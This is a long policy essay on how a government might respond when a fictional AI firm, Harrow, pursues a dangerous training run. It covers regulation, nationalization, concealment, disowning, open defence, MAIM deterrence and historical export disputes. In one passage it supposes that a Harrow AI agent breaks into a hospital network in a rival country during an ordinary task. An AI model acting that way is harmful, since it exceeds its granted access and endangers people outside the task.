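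Nobody knows how likely an attack would be. Patell and Guest observe that experts differ dramatically on the chance of preventive war, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but players don't suffer the consequences of the wars they start. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high for both an American national project and a standoff based on sabotage, and as medium for a world where companies build AI with little interference. These ratings are their own judgement, and they favour an internationally coordinated halt.

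A state project might also stay vulnerable for longer than its supporters hope. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could compromise. A government that took over Harrow would inherit those components. The rival could then still harm the project through covert sabotage, and might feel less need to resort to bombing.

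### Tighter control in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a month-by-month story in which the US and Chinese governments take more control of their AI firms as the rivalry between them grows. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess about what would happen next. Because it is a story, it can suggest how a takeover might happen but can't show that one will.

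In the scenario, China is the first country to start nationalizing AI research, in mid-2026, because it is behind. Over the following year, its best researchers join a group led by a fictional company called DeepCent. More than 80% of the country's new AI chips go to a new data centre in a secure zone beside a nuclear power station.

The US government moves more slowly. In February 2027 a cabinet member raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story. Industry advisers persuade the president that this would ruin the company, so the government only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Chinese spies then steal the weights of the company's best model. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little serious damage because China has cut its secure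 zone off from outside networks.

By August, American officials have a plan to seize the data centres of weaker companies under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The officials also ask the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China has an interest in arms control because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

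Government control in this story is mostly a way to speed up development and keep secrets. Neither government takes over a company to reassure the other. The failed cyberattack also raises a problem for MAIM, because centralization helps protect the Chinese project from the kind of sabotage that is supposed to deter it. A hardened site would leave physical attack as the main option, which is much more dangerous to threaten.

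### The American debate over public ownership

In 2026 public ownership of AI companies became a serious topic in American politics, for reasons that had little to do with foreign threats. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock. The government would get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so it could block decisions that hurt the public. He argued that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and control. Fortune (2026) described the plan as unlikely to become law, although Ma (2026) reported that President Trump had hinted he liked the idea of public stakes.

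The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders first preferred a public alternative to the private labs. They later argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) that the government should take over the two companies if investors gave up on them. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, and data centres would operate like public utilities. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize AI companies without paying and suggests using the Defense Production Act. Ackerman calls this a question of sovereignty, though the contest is between the public and the companies' wealthy owners.

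In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all such plans, from outright nationalization to "soft" versions such as equity stakes. Thierer argues that officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support, and prefers generally applicable regulations or broad taxes. The essay mentions national competitiveness, but its main concerns are innovation and freedom.

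Security Boulevard's *Senator Sanders Wants to Own AI Companies* (2026) discusses foreign adversaries more directly. It objects that a public fund with seats on every board would give Chinese, Russian and Iranian spies one target instead of many. But none of these writers argues for or against ownership on the grounds that another state might threaten the United States over its labs.

A market crash or a popular campaign against billionaires could therefore lead to a takeover, and a rival would still have to decide what it meant. Chinese analysts who already treat American companies as part of American power might not believe that the reasons were domestic. The plans would also change the host's incentives. Schneier and Sanders (2026) write in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies may welcome state shareholders because they expect the government to adopt policies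 that protect its investment. Board seats might let the government cancel Harrow's run, but a treasury that owned half of the company would lose money by doing so.

### When each response steadies deterrence

Regulation makes deterrence more stable when the rival can verify compliance from outside and would discover a breach before the run succeeded. Harrow's host would have to pause the run within the eight weeks, let outside inspectors look for undeclared sites, and apply the same limits to its own laboratories. The host could pass the statute later, because a visible pause would give the rival a reason to extend its deadline.

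Takeover needs stricter conditions. The host has to take control in order to limit the work, and it has to show that this is its purpose before it gathers the country's chips and researchers in one place. A rival has the most reason to attack between the announcement of a national project and its completion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that rivals could sabotage an underground site throughout its long construction, and they recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres at all. If the host merged its labs first and offered inspections afterward, it would be asking the rival to wait through the most dangerous period. In the constructed example, takeover was worthwhile only if openness more than halved the chance of punishment, and a few site visits would probably not reduce it that much.

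Buying shares in Harrow does little for stability by itself. It makes the host look more responsible for the firm without giving the rival any new information. Directing the firm by contract or order is more useful in a crisis, because the host may be able to stop the run quickly and can publish the order. But the host could use the same legal power to restart the run a month later, so the rival would still want inspectors on site.

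A multinational project could do better if the rival were a member. The rival's engineers would see the work, and the rival would share in the results and have much less reason to attack the site. Hendrycks and colleagues say that policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project. An alliance that excluded the rival might seem more legitimate to its members, but the rival could see it as a larger bid for dominance, with more governments to threaten.

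## Concealment, disowning and open defence: the strategic arguments

If Harrow's host government lets the training run go ahead, the rival has to decide whether to tolerate it. Concealment limits what the rival can see. Disowning Harrow leaves the rival unsure whom to bargain with, and an open defence means the rival would lose more by attacking.

### How much a rival can see

MAIM requires each side to notice when the other is close to a bid for dominance. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China can do this reliably. Governments watch computing power, chips and data centres, but progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, which cost far less to build than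 its American counterparts.

Progress may also come in bursts too fast for analysts to follow. At least a dozen American labs, some with several sites, are working on frontier models. A spy who can measure a lab's progress can probably steal its work too, so the host has good reason to keep spies out.

Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a surge toward superintelligence and start sabotaging the effort. Washington might also miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. A frightened government may think the second mistake is worse and attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to attack even earlier.

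Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a similar objection in 2025. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence about the other side's progress will rarely be good enough to justify a war and that there is no obvious point at which to start one. The three had also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

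In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare the problem with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI developer can advance in steps so small that none seems worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They answer that any race to superintelligence has this problem, and that MAIM at least adds talks, inspections and a known ladder of escalation. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

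The first answer seems right, but it doesn't help the rival see what is happening, and hiding Harrow's run would make that harder. The comparison with the power grid is less convincing because everyone notices a blackout, while a company could hand its research over to AI systems without any change visible from outside.

*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Two of them are that the threatening state can monitor the red line and that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to monitor, but a company with a much more efficient algorithm could take the unwanted action while staying under the limit. A ban on fully automated research, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja propose, has no such loophole but is much harder to monitor.

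### What a host can hide

The data centre is the hardest thing to hide, partly because of the heat it gives off. Wildeford and Delaney think that underground sites, or training spread across many locations, may eventually let a project proceed in relative secrecy. But Harrow's host could not build such a site in the eight weeks it has.

A host government could hide a building's purpose more easily than the building itself. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because an inspector with enough access to tell military from civilian AI would also learn a lot about the host's armed forces and companies. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because a visit to a power plant revealed little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

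Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might help with drones or warships, but it would help less with Harrow, whose general-purpose system would have no settled use until after the run.

Algorithms are the easiest to hide. A new training method may be known to only a few researchers, and if the host persuades Harrow to stop publishing, outsiders will see only that the papers have stopped. An unreleased model is somewhere in between, because outsiders can estimate the electricity and chips used to train it but can't test what it can do. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial incentives to keep breakthroughs fairly public. That is plausible for a model a company wants to sell, but Harrow might gain more by keeping its best model for its own research.

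The rival could therefore know exactly where to aim but not whether it should. Concealment tends to produce this combination, which is bad for stability.

### The case for hiding

A host may have innocent reasons for secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and Arnold calls security at Western labs "shockingly lax." Any government would want to tighten that security, whatever it planned to do with the model.

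Theft can also make an attack less likely. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country that can keep stealing the leader's models may never fall far enough behind to need to attack. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity as a possible policy, so that rivals could sabotage a project with software instead of missiles. But it is hard to imagine a government telling Harrow to stay vulnerable to foreign spies.

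Mazarr argues more directly for hiding AI infrastructure. The strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, would also disperse and defend it so that nobody could expect a first strike to work. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's certainty that the other could still retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike routine. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI sector more resilient.

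Mazarr would combine this with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects and with much better intelligence about them. But if both countries followed the advice, each would be hiding its work from the intelligence services the other relied on for reassurance. Redundant sites and good defences avoid this problem because a host can build them openly.

Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think that if a state hardens its project against sabotage and refuses to negotiate, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

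Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single project could suddenly give one country control over another. A hidden project would then be worrying but not an emergency. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a few months of automated research could open a gap that nobody could close, which would make a hidden project very alarming. The rival's view of how fast AI will advance matters more than the host's. Mueller stresses, in an essay in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe's, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even when they are wrong.

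### Preventive attacks on hidden projects

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) offers a theory of preventive war that fits this situation well. The theory starts from the observation that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. David Lake, discussing the paper on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, says the key to the model is that an investment improves a state's chances in war only after a delay, during which its opponent can attack.

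If an opponent can see a state's investment in weapons perfectly, there is peace. The state doesn't arm because it knows its opponent would attack before the weapons were ready. If the investment can go undetected, the state may be tempted to finish in secret and reveal its new strength when it is too late to prevent. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

Their main case is Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction only to a limited extent by then, but he had other reasons to keep inspectors out, including the fear that they would record where his other weapons were. Washington could not easily tell whether he was hiding a program to build weapons of mass destruction or being secretive for those other reasons.

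A hypothetical example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose a rival believes that 10% of foreign frontier projects are dangerous, and it attacks whenever it thinks the chance that a project is dangerous exceeds 15%. Monitoring catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Hosts hide 80% of dangerous projects and, mostly to prevent theft, 30% of harmless ones. The table shows what the rival should conclude about a typical group of 1,000 projects.

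| What the rival learns about a project | Dangerous | Harmless | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Monitoring finds nothing wrong | 10 | 855 | about 1% |
| Monitoring raises an alarm | 90 | 45 | about 67% |
| The host was hiding it | 80 | 270 | about 23% |

The last row comes from dividing the hidden dangerous projects by all the hidden ones:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.23.

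So if the rival discovers that Harrow's host was hiding the run, it attacks, even though the odds that the run is dangerous are less than one in four. Everyone in the example is acting rationally. The rival attacks because it thinks that missing a dangerous project would be much worse than attacking a harmless one.

If the rival could monitor all 1,000 projects, it would attack 135, 45 of which would be harmless. If it instead attacked every project it knew a host was hiding, it would attack 350, including 270 harmless ones, and would stop ten fewer dangerous projects. In this example, secrecy is a much worse guide to which projects are dangerous than even imperfect monitoring.

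Monitoring matters most when the rival is already suspicious. If the rival initially believed that 20% of projects were dangerous, it would attack without monitoring. A clean report from the same monitoring would lower its estimate of the chance that a project was dangerous to under 3% and prevent the attack. But if the monitoring caught only 30% of dangerous projects, a clean report would leave that estimate at almost 16%, and the rival would still attack. Arnold's doubts about observation therefore matter most in this case.

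The result also depends on how often hosts hide harmless projects. If they hid slightly more than half of them, discovering a hidden project would no longer push the rival past 15%. Routine security at every lab would therefore make secrecy less alarming, but it would also leave the rival with fewer projects it could check.

The example treats the number of dangerous projects as fixed, but in Debs and Monteiro's theory the host decides whether to take the risk. If the rival never attacked without proof, hosts would have strong reason to start dangerous projects in secret. If it always attacked without proof, no host would start a dangerous project it was sure to lose, so the rival would destroy only harmless ones. Hosts might therefore sometimes cheat, and the rival might sometimes attack.

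The rival will hesitate like this only if the chance of danger is exactly at its threshold. At a threshold of 15%, 85% of its attacks without proof hit harmless projects. If milder sabotage lowered the threshold to 5%, the share would rise to 95%. The mild first steps of MAIM's escalation ladder may therefore hit more harmless projects than a threat of missiles would, although each mistake would do less harm.

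Transparency might not keep the peace right to the end, either. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. In simplified form, let *q* be the chance of catastrophe whoever goes first, *D* the damage to each player, *V* the winner's prize and *S* what the loser gets. Going first is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, and letting the other player go first is worth (1 − *q*)*S* − *qD*. The advantage of going first is

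(1 − *q*)(*V* − *S*).

*D* no longer appears, so a bigger catastrophe doesn't make anyone more careful. Tan concludes that verification slows the race during development but can add instability in the final "breakout" stage, and suggests sharing the prize to reduce the temptation. Tan's players choose when to deploy, whereas Debs and Monteiro's can attack each other. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack keeps the peace when everything is visible. Inspections without penalties would be closer to Tan's race.

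For Harrow's host, the safest kind of secrecy is probably to declare the site and protect what is inside it. The rival would know that the run existed, and inspectors could check a few agreed facts without copying the model. The rival might still worry, but it would not have caught the host hiding anything. Many hosts will still be tempted to hide the whole run, because moderate threats can make concealment or denial their best choice.

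### Disowning as a way to save face

A host that disowns Harrow may be offering both governments a way to avoid escalation. In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) studied powerful states that secretly took part in foreign wars and found that secrecy helped keep those wars limited.

The most surprising case is the Korean War, in which both the Soviet Union and American officials worked to keep the Soviet role secret (Arbitter 2020, *Book Review*). The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns, and its records credit them with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft (H-Diplo 2020, *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*). American intelligence soon found out, and in late 1951 and early 1952 it was already reporting a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union (Winter-Levy 2019, *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*).

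Carson argues that neither government wanted a bigger war. If the public had known that Soviet pilots were shooting down Americans, hawks in Washington would have demanded retaliation. By denying it, Moscow also showed the US government that it accepted limits on the fighting, even if nobody there believed the denial. Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, compares such a denial to a diplomatic wink.

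In the Harrow case, the host could say it had known nothing about the company's plans. The rival could accept this in public while the host quietly pressured Harrow, and neither leader would appear to have given in.

Carson's evidence for this kind of bargain is fairly good. The theory accounted for both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. But John Schuessler, another reviewer, points out that great powers fight secretly in wars they could tolerate losing. Reiter adds that a secret force has to be small. China could not have rescued North Korea with a small force in 1950, so it sent a huge army and merely called the soldiers volunteers.

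A state that expects Harrow's run to end its independence has little reason to pretend to believe a denial. The argument works better for smaller incidents. If one of Harrow's AI agents broke into a hospital network in the rival's country while doing an ordinary task, the host could deny involvement, pay for the damage and make Harrow fix the agent. Both governments might be glad to end the dispute there.

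Moscow also controlled the Soviet pilots, so it could keep the air war within limits while denying that it was fighting. If Harrow really did act alone, though, the host's denial gives no assurance that the run will be kept within limits, because the host doesn't control it. A false denial is hardly better, since the host has then publicly given up its claim to be the one who can stop the work.

Companies are also bad at keeping quiet. Mueller notes that they have more influence than the American government over beliefs about AI, and strong incentives to attract investors by exaggerating what AI can do. The host might deny all knowledge of Harrow's run on the same day that Harrow's chief executive describes it to shareholders. In a democracy, an exposed lie is also dangerous for the leader who told it. Jessica Weeks makes this point about secret wars in the roundtable, arguing that voters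 may resent the secrecy even when they would have supported the war.

### What disowning leaves the rival with

The main argument against disowning is that it removes from negotiations the host government, the party that could make a deal. Deals over hidden conduct usually need monitoring or concessions, and only the host can admit inspectors or order Harrow to stop. If the host says Harrow's plans are not its responsibility, the rival can negotiate only with the company, which can't trade away export controls or promise arms limits.

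The rival can still bribe, hack or threaten the company. Mueller includes AI researchers and investors among the possible targets of a preventive attack. Delaney's ladder puts frequent assassinations of leading researchers above unattributed sabotage and below missile strikes. A rival that has heard the host disown Harrow may expect the host to tolerate a lot. But a government that wants nothing to do with a company will still be furious if foreign agents kill people on its territory. Disowning the company therefore makes an attack look safer than it is, which makes a serious miscalculation more likely.

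A believable denial also changes which danger the rival worries about. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use AGI built by a private American lab. If so, they would have less reason to fear American domination. But they would have reason to fear a lab that its own government couldn't control, and they may conclude that only sabotage would stop it.

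A far better version is for the host to say it didn't know and that inspectors are on their way. This saves some face and keeps a negotiator in place. But it only works in the short term, because once the inspectors arrive, the host can't claim ignorance of the next run.

Denying responsibility for a project differs from hiding who sabotaged it. Wildeford and Delaney count poor attribution among MAIM's weaknesses, because nuclear deterrence relies on knowing whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disrupting the project, not by retaliation, so no one needs to identify the saboteur. If someone corrupts Harrow's training data, the run fails regardless of who did it, and fear of this may be enough to discourage the project.

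That is a good answer about saboteurs, but it doesn't show that MAIM can also work when it is unclear who controls Harrow. A rival that wants the run to end without sabotage needs to know who can end it. Anonymous sabotage also fits badly with another of Hendrycks and Khoja's claims, that early attacks can warn a host that it has crossed a line. If Harrow's engineers blame faulty chips, the host learns nothing about what the rival wants. For sabotage to work as a warning, the host has to recognize it as sabotage and have a good idea who was responsible.

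### Open defence

An open defence avoids most of this confusion, because the rival knows whom to call and what it risks. Governments do defend their AI firms in public, as Beijing has done, though they rarely threaten war.

In Patell and Guest's model, retaliation raises *c*, the cost of fighting now. This raises *c*/*V*, the chance of betrayal that the rival will accept before it attacks. In the constructed example, a credible threat that doubled *c* would raise this threshold from 15% to 30%, so the rival would no longer attack if it discovered a hidden project, which carries a 23% chance of danger.

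But the threat may also convince the rival that the project is more important than it had thought, because governments rarely risk war over an ordinary chatbot. If the rival's starting estimate of the chance that the project was dangerous rose from 10% to 15%, its estimate for a hidden project would rise to 32%, and it would attack despite the higher threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy that would face this problem. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation, harden its AI projects and make it difficult for a rival to judge their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and note that it leaves an American victory possible. Because the strategy combines open defence with concealment, the rival would know that attacking was very dangerous but have no assurance that waiting was safe.

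The threat also has to be believable. Mueller argues that retaliating in kind may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's. The host would have to threaten something worse. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That might deter an attack on the whole power grid, but it is much less believable as a response to one failed training run.

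Attribution matters a great deal to the host, unlike the saboteur, because the host can't punish an attacker it can't identify. Open defence should therefore deter missile strikes better than it deters covert sabotage. A rival that took the host's threat to retaliate seriously might corrupt Harrow's data instead of bombing its buildings. That would be less likely to start a war, but the host would have failed to protect the company.

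James Fearon is more optimistic about a nuclear-armed host's ability to resist threats. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack beforehand. Submarines, decoys and randomized movements would leave too much uncertainty. If he is right, a nuclear-armed host can refuse an ultimatum over Harrow, and a nuclear-armed rival has less to fear from Harrow's success. Open defence would be fairly safe if both governments believed this, and most dangerous if only the host did.

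Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then attacks American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as Hendrycks and colleagues described it, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's rough judgements, but 17% is a very high chance of that kind of standoff.

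The larger problem with open defence is that it makes it harder for both governments to back down. While the dispute is about a company, the host can end it by refusing a permit. Delaney notes that the United States could slow down and cite its own safety worries, which would spare it the embarrassment of giving in. That excuse is hard to use once a president has promised to defend Harrow. Wildeford and Delaney expect critics to portray negotiation under threat as weakness and surrender to blackmail. The rival's leaders would face similar criticism if they threatened the host in public and then did nothing. The governments Carson describes kept quiet to avoid this kind of pressure from hawks.

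For now, international norms would favour a host making this defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as far outside normal behaviour. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they describe sabotaging a bid for total dominance as self-defence. The host's position is therefore stronger if Harrow is training another commercial model than if it is about to automate its research.

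This suggests a narrower form of open defence, in which the host promises to retaliate for an attack on any run that Harrow has declared and opened to inspection, but makes no such promise about undeclared runs. The rival would risk less by waiting, and Harrow would have a good reason to declare its runs.

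## Five cases of governments blamed for dangerous exports, 1862 to 2021

Harrow is fictional, but governments have often had to answer for companies that sold something dangerous abroad. In five well-known cases between 1862 and 2021, the United States was the accuser. Most of the exporters were private companies. The exceptions were a company owned by the Norwegian state and the head of a Pakistani government laboratory.

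### Britain and the Confederate warships

The Confederacy, the southern states that broke away in the American Civil War, had no navy when the war began and set out to buy one in Britain. Britain was neutral, and its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade anyone to equip or arm a ship there for a country at war. James Bulloch, the Confederate agent in Liverpool, took legal advice and had his ships leave port unarmed, then collect their guns outside British waters. The eight cruisers the Confederates obtained in British ports captured or burned more than 150 American merchant ships, according to *‘Due Diligence’ and the British Government’s Response to Confederate Ship Procurement* (Fanthorpe, 2025).

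The most destructive was the *Alabama*, which the Laird shipyard built at Birkenhead, near Liverpool. American officials gave plenty of warning. In a letter among the U.S. State Department papers on the case, Thomas Dudley, the consul in Liverpool, predicted that the ship would do "much mischief to our commerce" if nobody stopped it. Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, protested to the foreign secretary, Lord Russell, on 23 June 1862.

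A week later, the government's senior lawyers advised that the ship seemed to break the law if Dudley's claims were accurate. The customs department's solicitor then dismissed his evidence as mostly hearsay. Stronger affidavits arrived on 23 July, but officials sent them to a legal adviser who was too ill to read them, and nobody retrieved them for five days. The lawyers recommended detaining the ship on 29 July. It left that day, supposedly for a sea trial, and never came back. The order to seize it reached Liverpool two days later. The British government had taken 38 days to act on Adams's protest, which was too slow to stop the ship but would have been well within Harrow's eight-week deadline.

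Russell told Adams that, in strict law, the government had neglected no duty. Fanthorpe blames the *Alabama*'s escape on incompetence more than sympathy for the South. When the government tried to stop another cruiser in April 1863, for example, an official sent an urgent letter to the Isle of Man instead of Guernsey. But many Americans assumed that Britain had let the *Alabama* go on purpose. A rival may find it just as hard to tell whether Harrow's host is unwilling to stop the run or is incompetent.

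In early March 1863, Congress passed a bill that let the president license privateers, private ships with permission to capture enemy vessels. Their official purpose was to hunt ships like the *Alabama*, but the Confederacy had no merchant fleet for them to capture, and British diplomats concluded that they would harass British trade until a war broke out. William Seward, the American secretary of state, never said this explicitly. The historian Ephraim Adams, in a 1925 chapter reproduced on the website Historion as *The Laird Rams*, argues that the bill was the real threat and that it changed British policy within weeks. On 5 April the British government seized the *Alexandra*, another ship meant for the Confederates, to test the law. A jury decided against the government within a few minutes.

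The Laird yard was also building two ironclad rams that could break the American blockade of southern ports. Russell's lawyers again found no evidence that would stand up in court, and he told Adams that the government couldn't interfere. On 5 September Adams wrote back that if the rams escaped, "this is war." A few days later Russell assured him that they would not leave. One of the government's lawyers had supported detaining them only as a measure "of policy, though not of strict law." The government later bought the rams, which probably saved it from losing in court again.

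Adams believed his note had decided the matter. In *Diary of Charles Francis Adams, 1863*, he suspected the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, of arranging the announcement to hide any sign of intimidation. But according to Ephraim Adams, Russell had ordered the rams stopped on 3 September, two days before the note. In Fanthorpe's view, the government had taken the problem seriously from the start and made a finely balanced decision, with no sudden change of policy. A threatening state can easily overestimate the effect of its latest threat, and may then threaten too readily the next time.

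British officials worried about seeming to give in. The minister in Washington, Lord Lyons, wanted to stop the ships without letting Americans "think that they had gained their point by threats." In February 1864 opposition politicians accused Russell of yielding. Seizing the rams didn't end the trade. Weeks later, workers at a naval dockyard helped a former Royal Navy ship leave for the Confederates.

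Parliament changed the law only in 1870, five years after the war. The *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* banned building a ship, as well as arming one, when the builder had reasonable cause to believe that a country at war would use it. A minister who had "reasonable and probable cause" for suspicion could now detain a ship at once, and the owner had to prove that it was lawful. If the suspicion was unreasonable, the court could award the owner damages. British merchants had their own reason to want such a law. In 1863 a group of Liverpool shipowners had pointed out that in a future war Britain's enemies could have raiders built in neutral ports too.

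Britain and the United States agreed in 1871 to submit the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva. On 14 September 1872, the arbitrators voted four to one to order Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872) rejects the excuse that British law had been too weak and holds that a neutral government owes care "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure creates for others. By that standard, Harrow's host would owe a great deal of care and could not use its lack of a licensing law as an excuse.

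However, the tribunal refused American claims for indirect damage, as the Library of Congress's *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023) recounts. The tribunal also cleared Britain of blame for a merchant ship that left London and became the Confederate cruiser *Shenandoah* near Madeira. Britain became responsible only after the cruiser secretly recruited men in Melbourne, where colonial officials had been negligent.

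### Japan, Norway and the quiet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a committee in Paris. It banned selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could cut along more than two axes at once. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba, sold the Soviets four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. The machines could shape 30-foot submarine propellers smoothly enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computer controls. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), both companies obtained export approval by telling their governments that the equipment was much simpler than it was. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four more machines, disguised as drilling equipment.

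The sales became public in March 1987. An employee of a Japanese trading company may have reported them to COCOM, or the Pentagon may have noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. A member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and others called for a ban on the company's products. The US government also suspended Toshiba's general permission to import American goods, so officials would have to approve each sensitive item separately. Tech Monitor reported that the same rule applied to Kongsberg.

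Japan's prime minister accused Toshiba Machine of "betraying Japan," and the government banned it from exporting to communist countries for a year. The ban cost the company an estimated $100 million or more, several times what it had earned from the sales. A Japanese court later convicted the company and two executives (*Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, Los Angeles Times). The judge told them they had increased American mistrust of Japan as a whole.

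Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. It also investigated for seven months and published its findings. Most of the control systems had gone to companies in other European countries, which fitted them to machines and sold the machines to the Soviet Union, according to *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* in the Los Angeles Times. Norway's openness spread the blame among several governments, and American Senate staff were soon pressing France, Italy, West Germany, Britain and Japan to investigate as well.

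Both countries also changed their laws. According to declassified CIA talking points (1987), they recognized that their existing penalties had been too weak and strengthened them. Norway was also about to introduce a comprehensive export control law, according to a Reagan Library document dated 18 September 1987.

These governments could condemn the companies convincingly because the companies had lied to them. Their response came close to the best version of disowning, in which the host says it didn't know and sends in inspectors. Norway's claim of ignorance was weaker because it owned Kongsberg. King's College London notes that the company's links to the state made investigators reluctant to dig deeper. A host that took over Harrow might also have trouble investigating itself.

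Better laws could prevent new sales, but a Leningrad factory was already using the machines. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody seems to have known how much harm the sale had done.

### West Germany and the Rabta plant

In the 1980s, Libya built a large chemical weapons complex at Rabta with the help of companies from about a dozen countries. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* says Imhausen-Chemie, a West German company, played the central role. Libya claimed that the plant made medicines.

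The Reagan administration publicly accused Imhausen around the start of 1989, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to discuss how to prevent dangerous exports. But the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said West Germany would oppose American attempts to hold it responsible, according to JTA's *Germans to Investigate Firms Connections to Libyan Plant*. Prosecutors were already looking into an Imhausen subsidiary. After several days of what The Christian Science Monitor's *Weapons of Ill Repute* called "snappish denials," the government studied the American evidence and acknowledged signs that the accusation was true.

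The West German government had known more than it admitted. On 15 February 1989 it gave parliament a chronology, condensed in the Congressional Record's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989). The first entry is from 22 April 1980, when West German intelligence reported that Libya was developing a chemical weapons plant with the help of East and West German experts. The United States had also complained for years about other German exports, including in a November 1983 diplomatic note about equipment for Iraq's chemical weapons. These private complaints had achieved little until the accusations became public.

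Police arrested Imhausen's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, in May 1989, when prosecutors feared he might flee. He later pleaded guilty to export and tax offences and received a five-year sentence, though he still insisted the plant was for medicines. In *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison Gas*, JTA mentions a report that he was running his business from prison. Courts sentenced three more people, and twelve other cases were pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

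West Germany tightened its export controls in 1989 and 1990. In *Update on German Export Control Legislation*, Nowack and Zagaris (1989) write that concern among the German public, in parliament and in the United States sped up the work. An opinion piece in The New York Times, *Poison Gas Laws* (1990), complained that the rules still had gaps. Investigators later found that German companies had also supplied key ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons. Many of those sales may have come before the new laws, so they are poor evidence of whether the reforms worked.

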